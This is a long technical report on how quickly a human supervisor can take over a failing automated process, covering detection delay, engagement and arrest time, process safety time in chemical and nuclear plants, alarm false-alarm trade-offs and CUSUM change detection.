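# When a human must intervene in an automated process: detection delay, engagement time and stabilisation time

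## The intervention timeline and its parts

Many machines run a process on their own while a person watches. A control system holds a chemical reactor at its temperature, an autopilot flies an airliner through the cruise, a car keeps its lane and speed on a motorway, and an AI agent works through a task on a computer. The person has little to do until something goes wrong that the machine cannot correct. They then have to notice the problem, take over and bring the process back under control. The process continues in the meantime, so supervision prevents an accident only if the person can complete all three steps in the time available.

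Both of those times consist of shorter intervals with different causes, so a louder alarm may shorten one interval without affecting the next.

### What the supervisor does, and why taking over is slow

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes the work left to process plant operators once a computer controls the plant. They monitor the automatic system, and if it is not working correctly they either call somebody more experienced or take over themselves. Taking over requires the manual skill to stabilise the process and enough understanding to diagnose the fault, since the diagnosis is the basis for either shutting the plant down or recovering it.

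An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps a current mental picture of it, made up more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings. This picture takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before they take charge, to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has only been watching an automatic plant and must suddenly intervene has not had that time to prepare. They can either act at once on very little information or check and think first while the anomaly continues.

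Operators also need practice to keep their skill at manual control, which depends on judging how much to adjust the controls and when. Without it, a formerly expert operator may overshoot, correct too far the other way and make the process oscillate. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the operator's last adjustment. The out-of-practice operator also has to take over when the process is already behaving abnormally and takes more skill than usual to control.

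### From the anomaly to a steady process

A car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads. Roadworks close the lane some way ahead, and the car's software cannot find a way through the cones.

The *anomaly* is the fault, disturbance or wrong action that will lead to harm if nobody corrects it. Here it begins when the car enters the stretch of lane that ends at the barrier, with no plan for leaving it. An anomaly can occur even when no part is broken. In 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet while running in an automatic mode that fired on incoming threats unless a human overrode it. *Artificial Stupidity*, a 2017 Breaking Defense article on failed handovers between machines and people, attributes the shootdown partly to software that favoured firing. The anomaly was a wrong classification, which the crew could have corrected by vetoing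 the launch.

The *cue* is the alarm, request or visible sign that prompts the human to act. In the car, it is a chime and a message to take the wheel. The *detection delay* runs from the start of the anomaly to the cue or, if there is no alarm, until the human next looks at the sign that shows the problem. There was no alarm in a fatal 2016 Tesla crash that Breaking Defense also recounts. The car's sensors apparently could not distinguish a white trailer from the bright sky behind it, so the car neither braked nor handed over control. The driver, who habitually drove with his hands off the wheel, did not brake either.

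Automation can lengthen the detection delay by compensating for a developing problem. A controller that counteracts a slow leak or a drifting temperature keeps the readings normal, and Bainbridge warned that such "camouflage" can hide the trend until it is beyond control. When the anomaly becomes visible, the operator may have little time left to intervene.

*Engagement time* runs from the cue to the first effective corrective action. The driver hears the chime, looks up, recognises the roadworks, sees which lane is open, decides to move over, grips the wheel and turns it. The interval ends when the driver turns the wheel, because none of the earlier steps changes the car's path. Researchers who time drivers in takeover experiments have to be careful not to end the interval when a hand touches the wheel, which is easy to record.

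The crash of Air France 447 shows why the definition of engagement time needs the word "effective". On 1 June 2009, the airliner was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed indicators froze. The autopilot lost the data it needed and disengaged, which gave the crew a prompt cue and full control at once. Surprised and facing several different alarms, they could not work out what had happened. The junior co-pilot acted early and often, but he kept pulling back on the stick until the aircraft stalled and fell into the sea, killing 228 people. Because his actions were not effective, the engagement time never ended.

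After the driver turns the wheel, the car keeps approaching the barrier for a moment. Engineers would call the car's distance from a safe condition the deviation, which keeps growing for a while after the first effective action. *Arrest time* is the interval from that action until the deviation stops growing, which for the car means until it has left the closed lane or come to a halt. *Stabilisation time* starts at the same instant but lasts longer, until the process is back in its safe range and stays there. By then the car has settled in the open lane at a suitable speed, with a proper gap in front and no swaying.

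What counts as a steady end state depends on the process. Some plants can shut down cheaply and safely, but, as Bainbridge pointed out, an aircraft in flight cannot, so somebody or something has to stabilise it.

### The basic condition

*Time to harm* runs from the start of the anomaly to the harm if nobody acts, so in the car it ends with the collision. Process engineers have a closely related quantity, the process safety time. An intervention comes in time if

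detection delay + engagement time + arrest time < time to harm.

The *latest effective action* is the last moment when a correction still prevents the harm. It is usually the time to harm minus the arrest time. The *time available* to the human runs from the cue to that moment, so it equals the time to harm minus both the arrest time and the detection delay. The human is in time if the engagement time is shorter than the time available.

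The choice of starting point doesn't change the answer, as long as the analyst counts both the detection delay and the time to harm from that point. For example, one analyst might start the clock when the car enters the closed stretch, and another when the barrier comes within range of the car's sensors.

The subtraction that gives the time of the latest effective action is a simplification that can err in either direction. The result is too early when the correction begins to work at once. A car that brakes at a constant rate covers, while stopping, only half the distance it would have covered at its old speed, so the driver could start braking later than the formula allows, by half the stopping time, and still stop short of the barrier. The result is too late when waiting weakens the correction. For example, a chemical reaction that heats itself may, above some temperature, produce heat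 faster than the cooling system can remove it, and cooling then no longer stops the temperature from rising.

For some processes, no human can meet the condition. Bainbridge judged that manual shutdown is usable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response, however much it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. An automatic response is called a *fallback* when it makes the process safe because the human has not acted in time. For example, a car has a fallback if it stops itself when the driver ignores the chime.

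The condition does not include stabilisation time because harm usually comes from crossing a limit, as when a car reaches a barrier or a tank overflows. If the deviation stops growing before it reaches the limit, this anomaly will not cause the harm, however long the return to normal takes. But an unpractised operator may halt the deviation and then set it growing again, as in the oscillating process that Bainbridge described. Some harms also build up with exposure. Hot metal, for example, weakens a little more with every minute, so the time it spends cooling counts too.

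The human is not free for the next problem until stabilisation is complete. A driver who has swerved into the open lane has avoided the barrier, but has no attention to spare for a second hazard until the car is running straight again. Each anomaly therefore occupies its supervisor for the engagement time plus the full stabilisation time, although only the first part of the stabilisation time affects whether the harm occurs.

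### The same intervals in nuclear terms

Nuclear analysts have worked out the most explicit version of this timeline, which they use in human reliability analysis to estimate how likely operators are to fail at an action that a plant's safety depends on. *An Integrated Decision-Tree Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS) Method* (Xing, Presley and colleagues, 2013), a joint draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Electric Power Research Institute, sets out the timeline using a structure from older guidance on fires in nuclear plants. NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022) keeps the structure but moves some of the boundaries. The method is still in use, and NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for the agency's own risk analysts, includes a section on it.

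| General term | Nuclear term | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the anomaly | Start time, T0 | Often the moment the reactor trips (shuts down automatically), which may come after the original fault |
| Detection delay | Delay, Tdelay | In the 2013 draft it ends when the operators' display shows the cue; in the 2022 method it also includes the operators' acknowledgement |
| Noticing, diagnosis and decision | Cognition time, Tcog | Little difference, apart from the acknowledgement |
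| Execution, up to the first effective action | Execution time, Texe | Covers travel, fetching tools, putting on protective equipment and operating the controls; in the 2022 method it may run on until the plant reaches the required condition |
| Engagement time | Time required, Treqd = Tcog + Texe | Wider than engagement time wherever Texe runs on |
| Time to harm, or time to the latest effective action | System time window, Tsw | Depends on where the analyst ends the window |
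| Time available | Time available, Tavail = Tsw − Tdelay | Inherits the ambiguity of the window |

Arrest time and stabilisation time have no rows of their own because the nuclear scheme does not name them separately. It includes them in other quantities, so an analyst who applies nuclear figures to another field can easily count the arrest time twice or leave it out.

The first problem is how the system time window is defined. Both nuclear documents end it when the action is "no longer beneficial", which is the latest moment for effective action, so the window excludes the arrest time. Yet both give core damage as an example of that end point, and core damage is the harm itself. The latest moment for effective action coincides with the harm only if the action works instantly. Elsewhere NRC describes the window as lasting until a key measurement would cross its safety threshold without human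 intervention, which is a time to harm and includes the arrest time.

The definition of time required has also changed. Under NRC's 2022 guidance, analysts should count the entire time needed to achieve the desired plant conditions, and not stop when somebody opens a valve or starts a pump. In its example, a crew has to cool the reactor system and lower its pressure. Setting the controls to begin the cooldown is quick, but reaching the target temperature and pressure typically takes much longer, depending on the permitted cooling rate and on how many cooling trains and relief valves are working. Time required, defined this way, includes the arrest time and possibly much of the stabilisation time.

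The wide version of the time required therefore belongs with a window that ends at the harm, and the narrow version, which stops at the first effective action, belongs with a window that ends at the last useful moment. In a hypothetical case, a tank will overflow 30 minutes after a valve sticks. The alarm sounds at minute 5, the operator needs 12 minutes to open a drain, and the level keeps rising for another 10 minutes. It stops rising at minute 27, 3 minutes before the tank would overflow. An analyst who ends the window at the overflow but the time required at the opening of the drain compares 25 minutes with 12 and finds 13 minutes to spare. Another analyst ends the window at minute 20, the last useful moment, but still includes the 10 minutes of rising water in the time required, so compares 15 minutes with 22 and concludes that the operator can't prevent the overflow. Leaving out the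 arrest time is the more dangerous error because it overstates the time to spare.

It also distorts the *time margin*, which Xing and colleagues use to express how much room the operators have:

time margin = (time available − time required) ÷ time required × 100%.

A margin of 100% means the operators have twice the time they need. In the tank case the true margin is 25%, but an analyst who left out the arrest time would report 108%.

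The 2022 method includes the operators' acknowledgement of the cue in the delay, so an analyst who also includes noticing the cue in the cognition time counts it twice. Even if it is counted only once, where it is counted affects the margin. Moving a minute from the time required to the delay doesn't change the spare time, but the percentage margin rises because the spare time is divided by a smaller time required, even though the operators are no faster. To avoid these problems, this report ends the detection delay when the cue appears and counts everything the human does after that, including acknowledging the cue, as engagement time.

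### Why the number of anomalies matters too

The basic condition applies to one anomaly at a time. Over a year, the expected number of late interventions is the number of anomalies multiplied by the chance that each intervention is late. If that chance is one in a hundred, a plant with one anomaly a year would average one late intervention a century. A supervisor who responds just as quickly but handles ten anomalies a day would average one every ten days.

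When anomalies are frequent, a second one can also begin while the supervisor is still stabilising the first. The supervisor then takes longer to respond to the second cue, which lengthens the engagement time for that anomaly. NRC lists simultaneous events that need the same people and equipment among the factors that can change the time required. It also tells analysts to allow for the time that one response takes away from the next.

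An operator's chance of intervening too late depends partly on practice, and operators get little practice when interventions are rare. Bainbridge observed that operators who deal with alarms throughout the day get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it as part of their normal work. Operators of a plant that almost never needs them don't get this experience, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

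## How long the process allows before harm

If nobody intervenes, the time to harm depends on the process alone, so engineers can estimate it before they know who will be on shift. They need to know the state of the process when the anomaly starts, the state at which it causes harm, and how fast it moves from one to the other. The speed is often the hardest to estimate because it can change along the way.

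### Process safety time

Engineers in chemical plants and refineries usually call the time to harm the "process safety time". IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, defines it as the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety system does not act.

Two engineers at the contractor Amec Foster Wheeler, Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, estimate it with a single division:

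process safety time = (hazard value − alarm set point) ÷ rate of change.

The hazard value is the temperature, pressure or level at which the harm occurs, and the alarm set point is the reading at which the alarm sounds. If a vessel bursts at 10 bar, its alarm sounds at 6 bar and the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute, the vessel will burst (10 − 6) / 0.5 = 8 minutes after the alarm.

Akintoye and Harrow quote the standard's definition shortly before they give the formula, but the definition measures time from the failure and the formula measures it from the alarm, so the formula leaves out the detection delay. If the pressure in the vessel was 4 bar when the fault occurred, it took 4 minutes to reach the alarm level, and the time to harm is 12 minutes, 8 of them after the alarm. An analyst who mistakes the 12 minutes for the time after the alarm gives the operator 4 minutes that have already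 passed. An analyst who takes the 8 minutes as the time to harm and subtracts the detection delay again gives the operator only 4.

In the *Kenexis Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), Ed Marszal, a member of the committee responsible for IEC 61511, gave an example of how long this first stretch can last. The pump that supplies coolant to a reactor fails, but coolant keeps flowing for a while under its own momentum. Heat then builds up in the vessel, and the temperature climbs through its normal range before it reaches the set point. The sensor's reading lags behind the vessel's temperature because the sensor sits in a protective tube that also has to warm up. Minutes may pass before the safety system has anything to respond to, and Marszal advises against counting them as part of the time it has to act.

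He said the committee planned to use a new term, "maximum equipment response time", in the standard's requirement on response times. This interval starts when the sensor becomes hot enough to trigger the safety system. The set of documents IEC (2026) published in February still contained the 2016 text of the main part, with its 2017 amendment.

Definitions also differ over where the interval ends. IEC 61508, a more general standard for electronic safety systems, ends it at the deadline for completing the action that would prevent the hazardous event, according to the definition quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. IEC 61511 ends it at the event itself, though it includes a note that designers should allow for lags such as the time a vessel takes to cool. That lag is part of the arrest time. Anyone who uses Akintoye and Harrow's formula to find the time available to an operator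 therefore still has to subtract the arrest time.

### Three alarms on a xylene column

Akintoye and Harrow applied their method to the design of a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. They focused on a column that separates a heavy feed into lighter compounds, such as benzene and xylenes, and heavier residues. A fired heater boils the liquid at the bottom of the column. At the top, condensers cool the vapour, propylene refrigerant chills what is left, and a compressor removes the remaining gas.

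For each hazard, they chose the variable most closely associated with the harm. The value at which equipment fails can be very uncertain, so they used its design limit, such as a vessel's maximum allowable working pressure. They estimated the variable's rate of change from the flows of material and energy and the dimensions of the equipment, then used the formula to get a first answer.

They then checked and adjusted that answer with a dynamic simulation, which calculates how the whole unit changes from moment to moment. It included the pipes and shutdown valves as well as the main equipment. In each scenario, they let the simulated unit settle at its normal operating values, introduced a disturbance, and measured how long it took to get from the alarm set point to the limit.

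| Variable and disturbance | Normal value | Alarm | Limit | Share of the distance to the limit already covered at the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressor discharge temperature, after the refrigerant valve closes | 62 °C | 80 °C | 120 °C | 31% |
| Column pressure, after the valve on the overhead line closes | 0.6 barg | 0.9 barg | 5.3 barg | 6% |
| Liquid level in the column's sump, after the feed stops and a failed level sensor makes the outlet valve open fully | 33% | 20% | 5% | 46% |

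Barg is pressure in bar above atmospheric pressure. The last column is calculated from the other three. The danger in the third scenario is that vapour escapes through the bottom of the column once too little liquid is left to block it. Akintoye and Harrow assumed that this happens when the liquid falls below 5 per cent.

All three times were well below the minimum of 20 to 30 minutes that an industry guideline recommends allowing an operator to respond to a safety alarm. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the three alarms could count as an independent protective layer, a safeguard that a risk analysis can rely on separately from the others. They still used the calculated times and the severity of the consequences to decide which alarms should have priority on the operator's display.

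The table also shows how much an earlier alarm could help. If the column pressure rose at a constant rate, an alarm set at the normal pressure would give the operator only 7 per cent more time than the alarm at 0.9 barg. For the sump level, the same change would add 87 per cent. Any practical gain would be smaller, because an alarm set at the normal value would sound all the time. An earlier alarm therefore can't give the operator enough time to deal with rising pressure. The operator would need a slower process, a higher pressure limit or help from an automatic system.

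The study doesn't prove that an operator would always be too late. The equipment might survive beyond its design limit, which would make the true time to harm longer. Akintoye and Harrow also compared their times with a general guideline, not with measured responses from operators of this column. But designers have to decide which safeguards to rely on before the plant has operators whose responses they can measure, and a design limit is a sensible threshold for harm when nobody knows exactly where the equipment will fail.

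### When the deviation accelerates

The formula assumes a constant rate of change. If the deviation accelerates and the analyst uses its rate at the alarm, the formula overestimates the time before harm.

Suppose a reactor's alarm sounds at 10 °C above its normal temperature, and the reactor will rupture at 80 °C above normal. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute when the alarm sounds, a straight-line estimate gives the operator 70 ÷ 2 = 35 minutes before rupture.

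Now suppose the reaction produces more heat as it gets hotter, so the rate of rise is always proportional to the excess temperature. The excess then grows exponentially, doubling about every 3.5 minutes from 10 to 20, 40 and 80 °C. The reactor ruptures after 10.4 minutes, less than a third of the straight-line estimate. An operator could not distinguish the two cases by the temperature reading or its trend at the moment of the alarm.

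If the hazard value is *r* times as far from normal as the alarm set point, the straight-line estimate for exponential growth is too long by a factor of

(*r* − 1) ÷ ln *r*.

Here *r* is 8 and the factor is 3.4. With an alarm halfway to the limit, *r* is 2 and the factor is only 1.4, but the operator has just one doubling, or 3.5 minutes, left. Updating the estimate from the latest trend makes it more accurate, but each new estimate is still too long. At 40 °C above normal, the temperature is rising by 8 °C a minute, so the operator would estimate 5 minutes to the rupture when the true figure is 3.5.

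The formula would give the right answer if it used the average rate over the whole rise, which is 6.7 °C a minute in this example. Akintoye and Harrow do define their rate as an estimate over the course of the event. But an analyst can't know that average without knowing how the temperature will develop, which is what the simulation calculates.

Some deviations slow down instead. A tank that leaks through a hole in its base loses water more slowly as the level falls, so a straight-line estimate from the initial rate underestimates the time available. This error is safer for the operator, but it may lead designers to pay for an automatic system they don't need.

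### Finding the latest successful action in a reactor

In a nuclear reactor, the temperature may give almost no warning until late in an accident. When a plant loses the water supply that carries heat away from its reactor, the fuel can stay covered and cool while the coolant boils off. In the simulations in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3* (Prošek, Mavko and Čepin, 2009), the core started to heat up only when about a third of the normal coolant mass remained. A straight line through the earlier temperatures would have suggested no danger.

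Nuclear engineers therefore use thermal-hydraulic codes, programs that calculate how water, steam and heat move through a plant. Prošek and colleagues used one called RELAP5 with a detailed model of the Krško plant in Slovenia. They simulated each accident several times, with the operators acting later in each run. A run failed if the hottest part of the fuel or its metal cladding stayed above 650 °C for more than 30 minutes, if the core passed 1,075 °C, or if the pressure in the reactor system exceeded its limit. The time window was the longest delay that still gave a successful run.

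A window found in this way ends at the latest effective action, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate the arrest time separately.

| Accident and operator action | Time window | Time operators needed in a training simulator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak, high-pressure injection pumps unavailable: start backup feedwater and open a steam relief valve | 100 minutes | 1–10 minutes | 90–99 minutes |
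| Loss of normal feedwater: start backup feedwater | 60 minutes | 1–10 minutes | 50–59 minutes |
| Leak without an automatic safety signal: start safety injection by hand | 20 minutes | 2 minutes | 18 minutes |

Prošek and colleagues counted the windows from the start of the accident, so any detection delay must also fit within the difference. In the second accident this delay is probably short, because the reactor trips after 53 seconds, which gives the crew an obvious cue.

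In the small leak, the time window depends on which action the operators take. The backup pump supplies water to the steam generators, the vessels in which the reactor's heat turns water into steam. In the first set of runs, the operators only started this pump. This left no time window, as the core overheated even with no delay, because the relief valve opened and closed automatically and let out too little steam. In another run, the operators opened the valve fully at once but had no pump, and the steam generator was empty after 40 minutes. When they did both, they could wait 100 minutes. A run with a delay of 120 minutes failed, so the true limit lies between the two, and Prošek and colleagues took the lower figure.

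### Time to collision on the road

For a car, the closest equivalent is time to collision, the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it. A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary barrier 150 metres away has a time to collision of 5 seconds.

The driver can use only part of that time, because braking alone cannot prevent the collision once the car is closer to the barrier than its stopping distance. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking at least 1.9 seconds before the collision would occur. This leaves 3.1 seconds to notice the barrier and react. On a wet road where the car can brake only half as hard, the stopping distance doubles and the driver has 1.25 seconds to notice and react, although the time to collision is still 5 seconds.

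Time to collision is another straight-line estimate. If one car follows another at a distance of 30 metres and both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the gap isn't closing, so the calculation gives no collision. But if the front car then brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the driver behind does nothing, they collide after 3.2 seconds. A warning system based only on the current closing speed would not warn the driver before the front car braked.

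### How uncertain the estimates are

Prošek and colleagues considered how inaccurate their shortest window, 20 minutes, might be. Their simulated temperatures could be out by about 200 °C, in which case the limit might be reached 3 minutes earlier, and the timing of the peak was uncertain by about 2 minutes. The operators would still be in time, because they had 18 minutes to spare.

The 100-minute window is less certain. It applies to a leak 2.5 cm across, the most demanding size that needed the operators' help. In a leak twice as wide, the pressure falls by itself and the backup cooling starts, but the core heats up first. If the true temperatures were 200 °C higher than the simulated ones, this larger leak could also damage the core, and the operators would have much less time to act. Prošek and colleagues didn't calculate this shorter window because the larger leak contributes almost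 nothing to the plant's total risk.

They argued that precision matters only when an important action has little time to spare. Their method assumes that a colleague or supervisor may catch an operator's mistake if the crew has at least 10 minutes more than it needs. Without this assumption, the estimated frequency of core damage rises from 2.5 to 4.4 per 100,000 years of reactor operation, and the whole increase comes from the action after a loss of feedwater. A small error in the window could therefore change the result a great deal if the spare time for this action were close to 10 minutes, but it is at least 50 minutes.

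Dawson, Rychkov and colleagues (2016), in *Advanced Thermal Hydraulic Simulations for Human Reliability Analysis*, studied the uncertainty on a larger scale by simulating 44,592 leaks in a reactor in normal operation. They varied the leak's size, how easily water flowed through it, the reactor's power and other inputs. For each run they recorded the time from the first indication of a leak until water no longer covered the core. The times depended heavily on these inputs and fell into several clusters by leak size. Leaks less than about 3 cm across always left more than 90 minutes, while the largest, at 5 cm, often left less.

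In the scenario that Dawson and colleagues examined, steam from the leak sets off a fire alarm, and the crew follows the fire procedures instead of starting safety injection. The French utility EDF had estimated the probability of this failure at 0.22, using cautious assumptions about the time available. Using the simulated times reduced the estimate to 0.0052, about a fortieth of the original.

A single figure for the time available can also make the risk look too small. Dawson and colleagues used a scale that gives the crew a 90 per cent chance of failing to correct its mistake in 30 minutes, 10 per cent in 75 minutes and 1 per cent in two hours. If half of all leaks leave 30 minutes and the other half leave two hours, the average is 75 minutes, which implies a failure rate of 10 per cent. The true rate is about 46 per cent, because the crew fails in 90 per cent of the fast leaks and 1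 per cent of the slow ones. Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that single values for the time required can hide the risk that comes from differences between crews and plant conditions.

Chang (2024) of the NRC notes in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis* that risk assessments commonly give analysts only one value for the time available. Chang found "little information" on how to estimate the uncertainty in that value and recommends using fixed values until guidance exists. Operators' earlier actions can also change the time they have left. For example, adjusting the flow of feedwater changes how soon a steam generator overfills.

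The NRC has also asked experts how to estimate the time required and the time available. Coles, Baweja and Jefferson (2024), in *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application*, describe a two-and-a-half-hour workshop with six specialists, and two more contributed by email. The organisers asked about methods, good practice and pitfalls but not for numerical estimates, so the exercise produced no new data on how widely the time available varies.

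## Detection delay: from the anomaly to the cue

The detection delay runs from the start of the anomaly to the cue. It includes the time the process takes to move from its normal state to the alarm threshold, the sensor's lag behind the process, and the time the electronics take to handle the signal. Engineers often add a waiting time to suppress false alarms. If there is no alarm, the delay depends on how often somebody checks the process, which the next section covers.

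### Where the delay comes from

In the pressure vessel from the previous section, the pressure rises by 0.5 bar a minute and reaches the 6 bar alarm threshold 4 minutes after the fault. If there were no other delays, the operator would then have 8 minutes to intervene.

Real sensors respond to a change gradually. Engineers describe a sensor's speed by its time constant, which is often the time it takes to show 63 per cent of a sudden change. If the variable rises steadily, the reading soon lags the true value by about one time constant, so a pressure sensor with a time constant of 10 seconds delays the vessel's alarm by about 10 seconds. A temperature sensor in a protective tube, like the one Marszal described, lags further.

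The alarm system then has to detect and process the signal. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Guidance Notes on Response Time Analysis for Programmable Electronic Alarm Systems* (2018) divide this time into a state detection delay, before the system picks up the changed signal, and a processing delay, in which it receives the input, runs the alarm software and sends the result to a display. The delay is longest when the alarm condition arises just after the software has read its inputs, because the signal then waits for the next cycle. In the guidance's main example, the two delays together take 300 microseconds, while the Bureau's rules allow two seconds.

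Delays that engineers add on purpose can be far longer. An on-delay holds an alarm back until its condition has lasted for a set time, so that a brief spike doesn't trigger it. If the reading hovers around the threshold, the timer may restart at every dip and the alarm may never sound. A deadband stops an alarm from flickering on and off by requiring the reading to fall some way below the threshold before the alarm clears. The International Society of Automation's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) warns that these functions can leave an alarm silent when its condition is true, or active when it is false.

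In another example from the American Bureau of Shipping, a ship's machinery slows down automatically 5 seconds after a reading crosses its threshold, and the software also delays the crew's warning by 5 seconds. Processing time delays the warning further, so it arrives just after the machinery has begun to slow, too late for the crew to override the slowdown. If the warning is delayed even longer, the slowdown may remove the abnormal condition before the warning is due, and the crew gets no warning.

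For the pressure vessel, a 10-second sensor lag, 2 seconds of processing and a 30-second on-delay bring the detection delay to 4 minutes 42 seconds, which leaves the operator 7 minutes 18 seconds. Most of the delay is the time the pressure takes to reach the alarm threshold, and lowering the threshold from 6 bar to 5 would save 2 minutes.

### Why an earlier alarm is more often false

A threshold close to the normal value gives an earlier cue, but ordinary fluctuations also cross it more often. Suppose a sensor's readings are independent of one another and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the normal value until a fault raises their average. The table compares four simple alarm rules, with thresholds in standard deviations (a measure of scatter) above the normal value.

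| Alarm rule | Average number of readings between false alarms | Average number needed to detect a rise of 1 standard deviation | Average number needed to detect a rise of 4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 2 | 44 | 6 | 1 |
| Three readings in a row above 2 | 87,000 | 296 | 3 |
| One reading above 3.09 | 1,000 | 55 | 1 |
| One reading above 4.75 | 1,000,000 | 11,000 | 4 |

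Changing the alarm threshold can make false alarms a thousand times rarer while delaying detection of a large fault by about three readings, but the same change makes the alarm almost useless for a small fault. An on-delay has a similar effect, as the rule requiring three readings in a row shows.

The right balance depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, Tematelewo (2024) looked for blocked rain gauges in weather networks, including one that covers much of sub-Saharan Africa. A late alarm means more lost data, while a false alarm sends a technician to a working station. A threshold on a single gauge can't identify a blockage, because a blocked gauge reads zero, which is also the most common true reading. Tematelewo therefore compared each gauge with its neighbours, using daily totals because they agree better between stations than shorter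 records do. As a result, an alarm has to wait at least until the day's total is complete.

### Adding up weak evidence with CUSUM

A rule that considers only the latest reading discards the evidence in all the earlier ones. That is why it is slow to detect small faults, as Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*. In the 1950s the statistician E. S. Page proposed a test that keeps this evidence, the cumulative sum test or CUSUM. It works as follows:

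1. The engineer specifies how likely each reading is in normal operation, *f*₀(*x*), and after the fault, *f*₁(*x*).
2. Each new reading *x* receives a score, ln(*f*₁(*x*) ÷ *f*₀(*x*)). The score is positive if the reading is more likely after the fault than before it.
3. The test adds the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero.
4. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a threshold *b*.

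In symbols, the total *W* starts at zero and after each reading becomes

*W*ₙ₊₁ = max(0, *W*ₙ + ln(*f*₁(*x*ₙ₊₁) ÷ *f*₀(*x*ₙ₊₁))).

Suppose normal readings have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fault raises the average to 1. The score then simplifies to *x* − 0.5. In this made-up series, the fault begins after the third reading.

| Reading | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
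|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

None of these readings looks alarming alone, and one of the four after the fault lowers the total. On average, though, a normal reading lowers the total by 0.5 and a reading after the fault raises it by 0.5, so the total keeps climbing if the fault persists. Without the reset in step 3, the fault would first have to cancel the large negative total built up over months of normal operation.

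### The smallest possible delay

The average score after the fault measures how much information each reading carries about it. Statisticians call this average the Kullback-Leibler divergence, *D*, and express it in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. If γ is the average number of readings between false alarms, then for large γ

smallest expected delay ≈ ln γ ÷ *D*.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements in text from language models, explains the formula simply. A detector needs ln γ nats of evidence to limit false alarms to one in γ readings. Each reading supplies *D* nats on average, so the detector must wait for ln γ ÷ *D* readings.

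Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM achieves this delay as false alarms become very rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, describes this as the first optimality result of its kind. His measure of delay assumes the least favourable readings before the fault. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that, for CUSUM, these are readings that leave the running total at zero when the fault begins, because any higher total would already be closer to triggering an alarm.

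For Gaussian readings whose average shifts by δ standard deviations, *D* = δ² ÷ 2, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats per reading. At one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the delay is ln(1,000) ÷ 0.5, or about 14 readings. At one per million, it is about 28. Halving the shift reduces *D* to a quarter, which raises the delay at one false alarm per 1,000 readings to about 55 readings.

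*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) describes the same trade-off in terms of CUSUM's threshold. The time between false alarms grows exponentially with the threshold, while the detection delay grows only in proportion to it.

A plant's sampling rate determines how many minutes these readings take. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested detectors on data with one sample every 30 seconds, or 2,880 decisions a day. At that sampling rate, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would produce about 29 false alarms a day, 0.1 per cent about three a day, and one per million about one a year. For the one-standard-deviation shift, going from three false alarms a day to one a year adds 14 readings, or 7 minutes, to the detection delay. An operator with 100 minutes to act can easily spare 7 minutes, but the operator of the pressure vessel would lose almost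 all the time available.

The formula estimates this extra delay more reliably than the total delay. In the example, a finer approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives CUSUM delays of about 10 and 24 readings instead of 14 and 28, but the difference is still 14.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the engineer knows what readings look like after the fault. If the test is set for a shift of one standard deviation and the real shift is less than half of that, the average score remains negative, so the total keeps falling back to zero and reaches the threshold only by chance. A variant called the generalised likelihood ratio test estimates the size of the shift from the readings. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that when false alarms are kept very rare, it can match the delay of a test designed for the actual shift, but it has to re-examine past readings each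 time a new one arrives. Versions that use only a recent window of readings reduce this work.

The readings must also be independent. In practice, readings taken every second share much of the same noise, because a passing eddy or a slow electrical drift affects many of them. Each extra reading therefore adds less information, so taking one every second instead of every 30 seconds cuts the delay by less than a factor of 30. The theory covers dependent readings if *D* is replaced by the average information that a reading adds to those before it. An engineer who ignores the dependence will expect an earlier cue than the detector can give, and may get far more false alarms than planned.

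Finally, the simple formula assumes that the fault appears at full size and stays that size, but many faults grow slowly. If the average shifts by a hundredth of a standard deviation with each reading, the early readings carry hardly any information, and it takes about 75 readings to collect enough evidence to keep false alarms to one per 1,000. Even this figure assumes that the test is set to the fault's actual growth rate.

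### Learned detectors can be accurate and late

Many newer detectors learn normal or faulty operation from recorded data, so engineers don't have to specify the distributions. Common accuracy measures leave out the delay. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) describes a widely used score that counts an anomaly as detected if the detector flags any moment of it, even the last. The paper also reports a stricter version that gives credit only for an alarm within the first five time steps of the anomaly.

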